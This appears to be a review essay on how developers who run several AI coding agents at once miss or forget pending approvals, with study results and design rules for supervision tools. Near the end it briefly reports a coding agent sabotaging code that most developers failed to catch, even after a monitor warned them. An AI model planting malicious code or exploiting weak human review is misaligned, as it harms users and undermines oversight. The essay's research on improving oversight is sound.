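Employers also influence whether people are willing to use such aids. Some clinicians see using a memory aid as admitting that they lack skill. Dismukes argues that organisations should support these measures instead of blaming people for lapses, and should collect data before and after introducing them. For example, an airline could record how often the take-off warning alerts crews who postponed setting the flaps, before and after introducing a standard reminder.

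## How people who supervise several AI agents lose track of them

Programmers who work with AI agents now leave tasks and return to them all day. A programmer describes a job in a few sentences and starts an agent, which reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or needs an answer. Meanwhile, the programmer may start a second agent on another job, and then a third. Each agent's continuing run of work is called an agent session. The programmer returns to a session to answer a question, approve an action such as deleting a file, or check finished work. A question, action or piece of finished work that is still waiting for the programmer is called a pending review.

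For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers and developers in their own organisation who regularly ran several sessions at once. Eight usually ran three. Each person's maximum ranged from three to eight, although one also handed small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. Their estimates averaged 45% of coding time with several sessions, 49% with one and 6% without AI. They usually opened another session because they were waiting for the first. One who ran five or six at a time reported "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

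People who supervise several AI agents choose when to leave a session, but they don't control when they will have to return to it, and they find this hard to predict. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily, one of whom said that an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

### What people miss and what they forget

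The people Long and colleagues interviewed returned to a session mainly when the agent had finished, had asked a question, had hit an error, or was taking unexpectedly long. Questions and errors needed immediate attention, but people missed these signals most consistently. One participant would come across a session that was stuck, and others occasionally discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

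Ten of the 14 participants arranged their screens to show every session at a glance. Some split one screen between two to four sessions, which made the windows so small that details were easy to miss. The other four gave each session a full screen and had to switch between them. With either arrangement, people often missed updates when they turned away, even briefly. One participant who followed three sessions using peripheral vision sometimes missed alerts while absorbed in one of them.

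Even someone watching a single agent can lose track of it. Ten of the 12 people Pu and colleagues interviewed often watched their agents work. One had missed the end of a run despite looking out for it, and said this happened "all the time".

People also forget what they asked for. One of the 14 concentrated on one window, then went back to another and "couldn't remember or even find" the instructions given there. Seven of the 14 kept text files of decisions and results, partly to check them later. The programmer Simon Willison described a related lapse in February 2026. He remembered to return to a whole feature that had existed the day before, but he had several agents working and couldn't find which copy of the project it was in. The code had been in a temporary folder and had disappeared when the computer crashed, but an agent could rebuild it from the saved session logs.

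Long and colleagues also surveyed 16 developers before testing a tool with them. Eleven had missed changes in an agent's status, 11 struggled to recall what they had already accomplished, and 15 had difficulty reconstructing the agents' decisions. Fifteen of the 16 described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel, so some of these problems may lessen with practice. The answers don't show how often each developer had these problems.

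### Less work, but demanding supervision

A larger survey suggests that agents can reduce a person's work and still be hard to supervise. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 203 developers who used coding agents. 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. About half the sample (101 people) reported both. Tracking changes across files, sessions or agents was among the most demanding activities, and 58% gave it one of the top two ratings.

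Agents write much of the code, so the person supervising them has to understand and check work they did not do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that developers found agents' code harder to review than their own because they had only a surface understanding of it. When they asked an agent to fix something, they felt they had to review the whole result again in case the agent had changed other parts. Someone who returns to a session therefore often has to learn things they never knew, as well as remember what they did.

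Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and identified four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched, possibly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Some relied on improvised signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. This sign is ambiguous, because the job may be hard, the agent may be repeating steps without making progress, or it may be waiting for the person. The interviews are more than a year old, and the habits of people who run several sessions may have changed since then.

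Developers also approve many actions without looking closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% often did so for at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files. The share was not significantly lower among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code (61%, compared with 67% of the others). Half of respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. People who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks tended to agree more strongly, but the correlation was weak (0.24) and can't show which caused which.

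Approving an agent's action without close review is not necessarily a mistake, since many actions are familiar and harmless, but it may be a memory lapse if the person has forgotten why the action could be risky. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that a good approver has to keep the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions in mind, and that current interfaces do not support this. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to them. The paper draws on earlier research into automation and does not measure memory load or approval fatigue among people supervising several sessions.

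### A forgotten approval request

A person supervising several agents can lose track of one request. Suppose a developer has three sessions. Session A is converting customer records to a new format, session B is fixing a login fault and session C is writing tests. The developer means to keep the old records until the finance team has finished its monthly report, but has not told the agent in session A.

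| Time | What happens | The missing cue |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The developer starts session A and turns to session B. | A set time or event for checking A |
| 10:12 | The agent in A requests permission to delete the old records, and stops. The request appears in a window behind B. | A sound, or a change where the developer is looking |
| 10:20 | The developer notices that A has stopped, assumes it has finished, and decides to look at it after B. | A label that tells "waiting for you" from "finished" |
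| 10:45 | The developer finishes with B. The tests from C are already on the screen, and the developer starts to review them. | Anything at the end of B that is linked to A |
| 12:30 | The developer leaves for lunch and then a long meeting. | A list of pending reviews at the moment of leaving |
| 16:30 | The developer comes across A. The request shows the delete command and a button to allow it. | A note that the finance team still needs the old records |

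Two different lapses occur here. The first is a lapse of monitoring. Until 10:20 the developer doesn't know that A has stopped, so they have no particular action to remember, only a general intention to keep an eye on the session. The second is a forgotten intention. At 10:20 the developer decides to look at A later, then forgets because the end of B is a poor reminder and C supplies new work immediately. The interrupted quiz also moved people straight on to new work.

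A participant who found a session stuck may never have seen the agent's question, or may have seen it, put it off and forgotten it. The interviews don't show which lapse is more common. A more noticeable alert would help with the first, but the second calls for a reminder when the person finishes the task they were doing instead.

The outcome at 16:30 can also vary. If the developer remembers the finance report, checks with the team and answers correctly, the review is *late* by more than six hours but otherwise sound. If the developer goes home without seeing A and assumes the conversion is complete, the review is *never done*. If the developer sees a plausible command, clicks the button within two seconds and deletes records that the finance team needs, the developer has done the review *without recalling its original purpose*.

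The last outcome resembles the pharmacy technician's error, because the person returns to the task but leaves out something essential. This outcome would look best in a timing study because it has the shortest resumption lag. The session log would show that somebody had answered the request.

### Nobody has measured the forgetting

No one has published measurements of how often people forget a pending review. Researchers have measured how long sessions and code changes wait, but people leave them waiting for many reasons besides forgetting.

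The most detailed figures come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which analysed logs of 4,265 sessions by 43 developers. The time between the end of an agent's work and the person's next message made up 92.3% of total session time. The median gap was 1.4 minutes, but one in ten was longer than 20.6 minutes and one in a hundred longer than 13.9 hours. *TraceLab* calls this time "human thinking", but it must also include meetings, sleep, work in other sessions and deliberate delay, as well as any forgetting. When Zhu and colleagues counted at most an hour of each gap, the share fell to 64.3%, so a small number of very long gaps account for much of the total.

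Like the mean resumption lag, these figures omit cases where the person never came back. A gap ends when the person sends another message, so a session that nobody returns to contributes no final gap, however long it has been waiting. The median session contained only one request. In many of these single-request sessions the agent presumably did what the person wanted, but some may contain a finished result that nobody read, and the timings can't be used to tell which.

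The same study gives some indirect evidence about approvals. Zhu and colleagues examined 253,391 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and subtracted the time each action took to run from the total time between call and result. The difference, which includes any wait for approval, was 0.13 seconds at the median and 10 seconds at the 99th percentile. Either these developers answered nearly all requests promptly or, more likely, the agent could take most actions without asking. A request that nobody ever answered might have no result to time, so this comparison could miss it too.

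Other records have similar limits. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 real sessions and found that agents were active for only 20% of the median session's lifetime. The idle periods ranged from seconds to whole nights and included waits for other agents and for people. *SWE-chat* (2026), another study of real sessions, leaves out idle periods of more than two minutes when it calculates time efficiency. That is reasonable for measuring efficiency, but it excludes almost any period in which somebody had forgotten a session.

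Agents also submit finished code as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of the accepted agent pull requests in one dataset were accepted within six minutes. Accepted requests with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. These times exclude requests that weren't accepted, and the records don't show whether a person or an automatic rule closed each one.

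*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports a "ghosting" rate of 3.8% for rejected pull requests on which a person had already commented. The rate therefore excludes pull requests that nobody remembered to review. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) cites research linking slow reviews to the reviewers' workload and availability and to the size of the change, so a long silence is poor evidence of forgetting.

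It would be fairly simple to measure directly what developers lose track of. At the end of the day, researchers could ask developers to list everything waiting for them, without looking at a screen, and compare this with the software's own list. For each item a developer left out, they could ask whether the developer had ever seen it and meant to deal with it later.

### How far the comparison with cockpits holds

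Without such measurements, the case for expecting people to forget pending reviews rests partly on research into other kinds of work. Of the five situations in which pilots forget, interleaving tasks is the most like supervising agents. Pu and colleagues argue that a person who leaves a running agent for another task still has to split their attention between the two, because the agent may finish, stall or need an answer at any moment. In their experiment, 16 people worked with agents. With the ordinary interface, they left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits, although the median wait was only 76 seconds. One participant said "your vigilance is everywhere", and several described having to interrupt the side task to check on the agent.

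Checking on agents while doing other work is much like watching the fuel gauges while doing other cockpit work. Pilots in a simulator looked outside less once other aircraft stopped appearing, and people may likewise check an agent less often if they nearly always find it still working. A stopped session is also a weak cue, like the start of the taxi checklist at Detroit. A developer who thinks "I'll look at that after this" has a deferred intention as vague as a pilot's plan to set the flaps "at the end of the taxi".

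The parallel with habit is less certain. Few people have supervised several agents for long enough to build routines as fixed as a flight crew's, and the people Long and colleagues interviewed had mostly improvised their own. Approving requests may be an exception. It is frequent and usually harmless, so people could come to do it by rote, as some crews do with checklist items. Developers also often supervise their sessions alone, so there is no equivalent of a second pilot to ask about session A.

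*Absences of hours* are much longer than most interruptions in the laboratory or the cockpit. Half the gaps that Zhu and colleagues measured were shorter than a minute and a half, close to the range that experimenters have studied. But one in a hundred lasted more than 13.9 hours, and the equations of the memory-for-goals model are no guide to gaps that long. A person who returns the next morning has to rebuild the context from what is on the screen, and a few seconds of preparation the day before may help mainly if the person used them to write a note.

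*The work can change while the supervisor is busy elsewhere*, as traffic does for a controller. An agent that is still running may have altered dozens of files. Even if an agent has stopped for approval, other sessions may have made changes since, so a command that was safe at 10:12 may no longer be safe at 16:30. One of the developers interviewed found that reconciling changes from overlapping sessions in the same project took longer than doing the jobs one after another.

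*Saved records* give developers an advantage over pilots. A pilot can't replay the last ten minutes to check whether somebody set the flaps, but a developer can search a session's log, and Willison recovered a whole feature that way. Records can restore the content of a task, but they don't remind anyone to return to it. Long records can also be hard to use, and one interviewee found the logs so overwhelming that they asked agents for short summaries instead.

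The consequences also differ. An aircraft can crash if nobody sets its flaps, but an agent waiting for approval normally stays stopped and leaves the old records intact. The main harm is delay, unless other work depends on the result. With agents, the more dangerous failure is often that someone approves a request promptly but has forgotten what the task was for. Advice that only helps people return sooner doesn't prevent this.

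Finally, *agents can issue reminders*, unlike a flap lever. A reminder about an approval request requires little intelligence, because the software already detects that the session has stopped and can start a timer. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* recommends that agent software give "waiting" sessions a separate status that includes the expected trigger or deadline for resuming. This is meant to free computing resources, but the same status could show people which sessions need their attention.

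Agents are worse at remembering to act on a condition, such as "ask me again when the finance report is done", than at a set time. *PM-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents' own prospective memory. On tasks that required monitoring, the best single-agent method was an automatic check every 30 minutes. Agents using it carried out 60.4% of the intentions that depended on watching the clock, but only 15.8% of those that depended on checking another source of information. An agent therefore can't yet be relied on to notice by itself that the finance team has finished. A simple timer could have brought the developer back to session A by 10:30, but unless the reminder also mentioned the report, the developer might just have deleted the records six hours earlier.

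## Tests of tools for returning to agents' work

Researchers have begun to test tools that help people keep track of agents and return to the agents' work. The tests so far measure how much people get done, how many of the agents' errors they catch, or how soon they start work again, but not how often they forget a pending review.

### Running more agents at once

After their interviews, Long and colleagues built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, that runs alongside a developer's usual coding agents. Its planner works out which jobs depend on each other or would change the same file, then proposes which agent should do each one. The tool records every session and condenses it into a page of notes and a one-line summary. A dashboard shows a card for each job, blue while the agent is working and green when it reports that it has finished. If the agent needs an answer, the card turns yellow,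 blinks and displays the question.

Sixteen developers each worked on two small apps for 20 minutes, one with ParallelPilot and one without it. Each app came with six tickets, or written requests for a change. Two affected the same file, and another two depended on each other. Without the tool, developers could still open several sessions, ask an agent for a plan and keep notes.

| Average | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
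|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help, from 1 to 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents, from 1 to 7 | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling in control, from 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the last. Eight developers finished all six tickets without the tool and 14 finished them with it, so the six-ticket limit may have hidden some of the benefit.

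The 63% rise in tickets per minute is large, but nobody knows which part of the tool produced it, because the researchers tested the tool only as a whole. The planner defaults to three agents, which may explain much of the increase in the number running at once. Developers also watched a five-minute video about supervising agents before using the tool, but had no equivalent training for the other condition.

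The number of completed tickets is a poor measure of code quality. Long and colleagues checked that each reported ticket corresponded to a real change, but developers did not have to review or merge the code. The sessions were also short, so developers had little time to forget anything, and the researchers acknowledge that the results may understate how hard it is to recover context. The short sessions may also explain why developers rated the log, which should matter most after a long absence, as less useful (5.09 out of 7) than the planner (6.63) or the dashboard (6.88).

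Developers said they were better at noticing when an agent needed them with ParallelPilot, but they felt little better at correcting it. They rated their success at redirecting agents 3.94 without the tool and 4.13 with it. When asked which condition made output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

Some users felt they had lost touch with the work. Two said that checking each session themselves had refreshed their memory of it, and another described using the tool as "giving up my internal representation". Hopkin had warned that air traffic controllers could suffer a similar loss if a computer managed their flight strips.

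### While the agent is still working

A better display can help people catch an agent's errors without watching it for longer. In *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 30 people solved arithmetic problems while a computer-use agent, which operates programs by clicking and typing, copied test scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers instructed the agent to make two random errors in each column. Every participant used three displays, each for two eight-minute sessions.

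The simplest display was a chat window containing the agent's messages. A second version added a small, always-visible window with a short summary of what the agent was doing. In the third, called Sidekick, this window also had a thumbnail of the agent's screen and a colour that changed from green to yellow, orange and red as the agent's actions repeatedly failed. The agent paused when the colour reached red. When participants returned to the spreadsheet, Sidekick replayed the agent's actions with a spoken summary, then marked the most recent ones.

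With Sidekick, the spreadsheets contained an average of 1.31 errors, compared with 2.51 for the chat window and 2.32 for the version with added text. Participants using Sidekick did not switch to the agent significantly more often or spend significantly longer watching it, and their arithmetic did not suffer. Their combined score on both tasks was significantly higher than with the added text, but only marginally higher than with chat alone (162.6 versus 148.3 points, p = 0.079).

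The summaries on return may have contributed to this result, but Chang and colleagues did not test them separately from the colours or measure how long people took to resume. Twenty-one participants said the colours were useful. But the window turned yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row, so a single wrong score should not have changed its colour. People may have found some errors through the replay or the marks on recent actions.

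The version with added text never changed colour, and one participant felt this "made it seem everything was fine".

Another approach gives people less reason to leave the agent's work. Pu and colleagues tested Sidecar, a second chat window beside the agent's own. Sidecar follows the agent's work, lists decisions the agent has made without instructions, and suggests other things to consider. It cannot change the work. Sixteen people used agents to make short videos or build small web tools, once with Sidecar and once without, for about 15 minutes each time.

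With Sidecar, participants spent 13% of their waiting time away from the agent's browser tab, compared with 35% without it. On seven-point scales, their median rating for fragmented attention fell from 6 to 3, and their rating for progress made while waiting rose from 2 to 5. But mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5. One participant described a "loop of thinking ahead", in which a new suggestion would arrive while they were still following up the last one.

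Six participants used the side chat to store ideas and draft instructions that they couldn't send without interrupting the agent. The side chat served as external memory for deferred intentions. Its advantage is that it sits beside the agent's chat, where the person will be looking when the agent finishes.

Sidecar prevents some interruptions, but the study did not test whether it helps people recover from them. Each participant also had only one assigned task. For someone with three sessions, an engaging side chat in one could make it easier to miss a question in the other two.

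### Coming back after a longer absence

In the closest test of a long absence, people returned to an academic search rather than to an agent's work. Momeni and Hoeber (2026), in *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring*, asked 36 computer science students to spend 15 minutes finding and organising sources on security problems in Internet routing, then continue a week later. Half wrote their own notes on each group of sources. The other half had AI-written summaries, which they could edit and check against the sources.

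| Average | Own notes | AI summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Time from reopening the work to a new search | 1 min 35 s | 55 s |
| Concepts in the final written account | 8.06 | 10.61 |
| Connections between concepts | 4.50 | 2.72 |
| Certainty at the end, from 1 to 5 | 3.52 | 3.10 |

Students with AI summaries restarted sooner and covered more material than students with notes, but related fewer ideas to each other and felt less certain. All four differences were statistically significant. Writing notes forces people to select and link ideas, which could explain why students with notes made more connections. The comparison may somewhat understate the value of notes, because students had only five minutes to write them in the first session.

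The 40 seconds that the summaries saved is a measure of how soon students began a new search, not of whether they knew what to look for. In the second session, each student corrected an average of 2.1 claims that had no basis in the cited source. Momeni and Hoeber used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so a newer model's output might need less correction.

For someone supervising agents, a missing connection between facts may do more harm than a missing detail. In the earlier example of a forgotten approval request, a summary of session A could include the command to delete the old records, but not the fact that the finance team needed them. The developer had never told the agent about that need, so only the developer could have written it down.

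The students' saved sources were also unchanged when they returned to them, whereas an agent's work may have changed. *Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to preserve line breaks in both the preview and the exported PDF of a worksheet. An hour later the agent reports that it has finished, but it has fixed only the preview.

They distinguish three easily confused problems. *Execution continuity* means the agent keeps running after the person closes the window. *Workspace recognition* means finding the right piece of work again. *Context recovery* means reconstructing the goal, the relevant change and a sensible next action. Existing terminal software can keep the agent running, and a list of sessions can help the person find the work, but neither would show that the PDF still loses its line breaks.

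Omo gives each piece of work a permanent place, which is a room the user builds in Minecraft in one version and a desk in a room inside a code editor in another. Hapuarachchi and Edwards hope that returning to the place will remind the user what they meant to do there. They have no evidence yet that Omo helps anyone but themselves. They also cite research in which walking through a doorway caused forgetting, and returning to the original room did not restore the memory.

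Their planned study would compare an Omo room with a list of well-named sessions and with a stable two-dimensional layout. Participants would get to know a few small projects, then leave and return twice, once after a brief pause and once the next day. While they were away, the agents would have asked a question, made an incomplete fix or changed something unexpected. A return would count as correct only if the person could state the original goal, explain what had changed and give an appropriate next instruction. The researchers would record unsafe instructions separately.

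This tests context recovery much better than the time to the first click does. But as described, the study itself would bring participants back to their projects, so it would not show whether a familiar room reminds anyone to return.

### Whether a quick return means a good review

A person can return promptly, feel confident and still approve faulty work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In another two it visibly failed the checks, and in the remaining two it was correct. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

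Participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Fixing a defect takes time, so this does not prove that slower reviews are better, but scoring by speed alone would have ranked the failures above the successes.

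In 65 of these 71 failures, participants did more than the required automatic check, but much of what they did could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code added up a member's charges and ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

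A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive.

These participants had read the requirements minutes earlier and could reopen them at any time. Someone who returns to an agent after several hours has to do the same kind of review with a weaker memory of the purpose, so they will probably do it worse, although none of these experiments tested that.

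Displaying an agent's steps more clearly is only a partial remedy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of such displays. The new design reduced the time people spent finding a computer-use agent's errors and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

Warnings can also fail. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. When a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

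### Whether the agent can keep track for the person

Software can keep a complete record of an agent's commands and changes, which no person could remember, but it is less reliable at describing what the record means. Hapuarachchi and Edwards found that Omo's status label still read "working" after the terminal reported that the agent had finished. They concluded that people can use a status label to decide where to look, but need to check the output to find out what happened.

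Agents can also do worse when their work is interrupted. In Switch-SWE, a test of seven coding agents, the agents completed fewer tasks when switched between unfinished ones. The cause may not be the same as in people. A coding agent works largely from text, including its instructions, the files and the record of the session, and it might do worse because that text has grown long or mixes two jobs. A lower completion rate does not show which explanation is right, so the result is not evidence for or against a theory of human memory.

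It does give people a reason to be cautious about assigning an agent a second job before it finishes the first. If each job has its own session, neither the agent nor the person returning to the work has to separate two tasks in one record.

The person still has to supply whatever the agent was never told, such as why the work matters, who else depends on it, and what would make the result unacceptable. Once written down, this information can appear beside the agent's question or finished work. An agent could also ask for it at the start, though none of these experiments tested whether people would answer carefully.

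### Design rules

The results support several rules for designing such tools. Rules marked "older work only" rest on research into interruptions and human factors and have not been tested on people supervising AI agents. The rules aimed most directly at forgotten reviews have this label because none of the agent experiments left a review waiting and recorded whether anyone returned to it.

| Rule | Support |
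|---|---|
| Give "working", "waiting for you" and "finished" different signals, and put them where the person is already looking | Tests by Long and colleagues and Chang and colleagues, each of a package with several features |
| Show a few important decisions that the agent made without instructions | Test by Pu and colleagues, with the cost of higher mental demand |
| State what the automatic checks leave out, and prompt the reviewer to test a specific requirement | Suggested by the errors that Dissanayake and colleagues observed, but not yet tested |
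| Give each job its own session | Switch-SWE, which tested agents and not the people supervising them |
| Combine an automatic record with a note in the person's own words | Suggested by the search experiment of Momeni and Hoeber, which did not test the combination |
| Allow a few seconds to note the purpose and next step before leaving | Older work only: experiments on preparing for interruptions |
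| Show pending reviews when the person finishes another task | Older work only: the interrupted quiz |
| Keep each review on a list until the person has dealt with it | Older work only: change tables and flight strips |
| Before someone answers an old request, show what has changed since the agent made it | Older work only: recovery aids for changing situations |

For the developer who forgot the approval request, a tool that followed these rules would have shown the delete command at 10:45, along with any changes since 10:12 and the developer's own note about the finance report.
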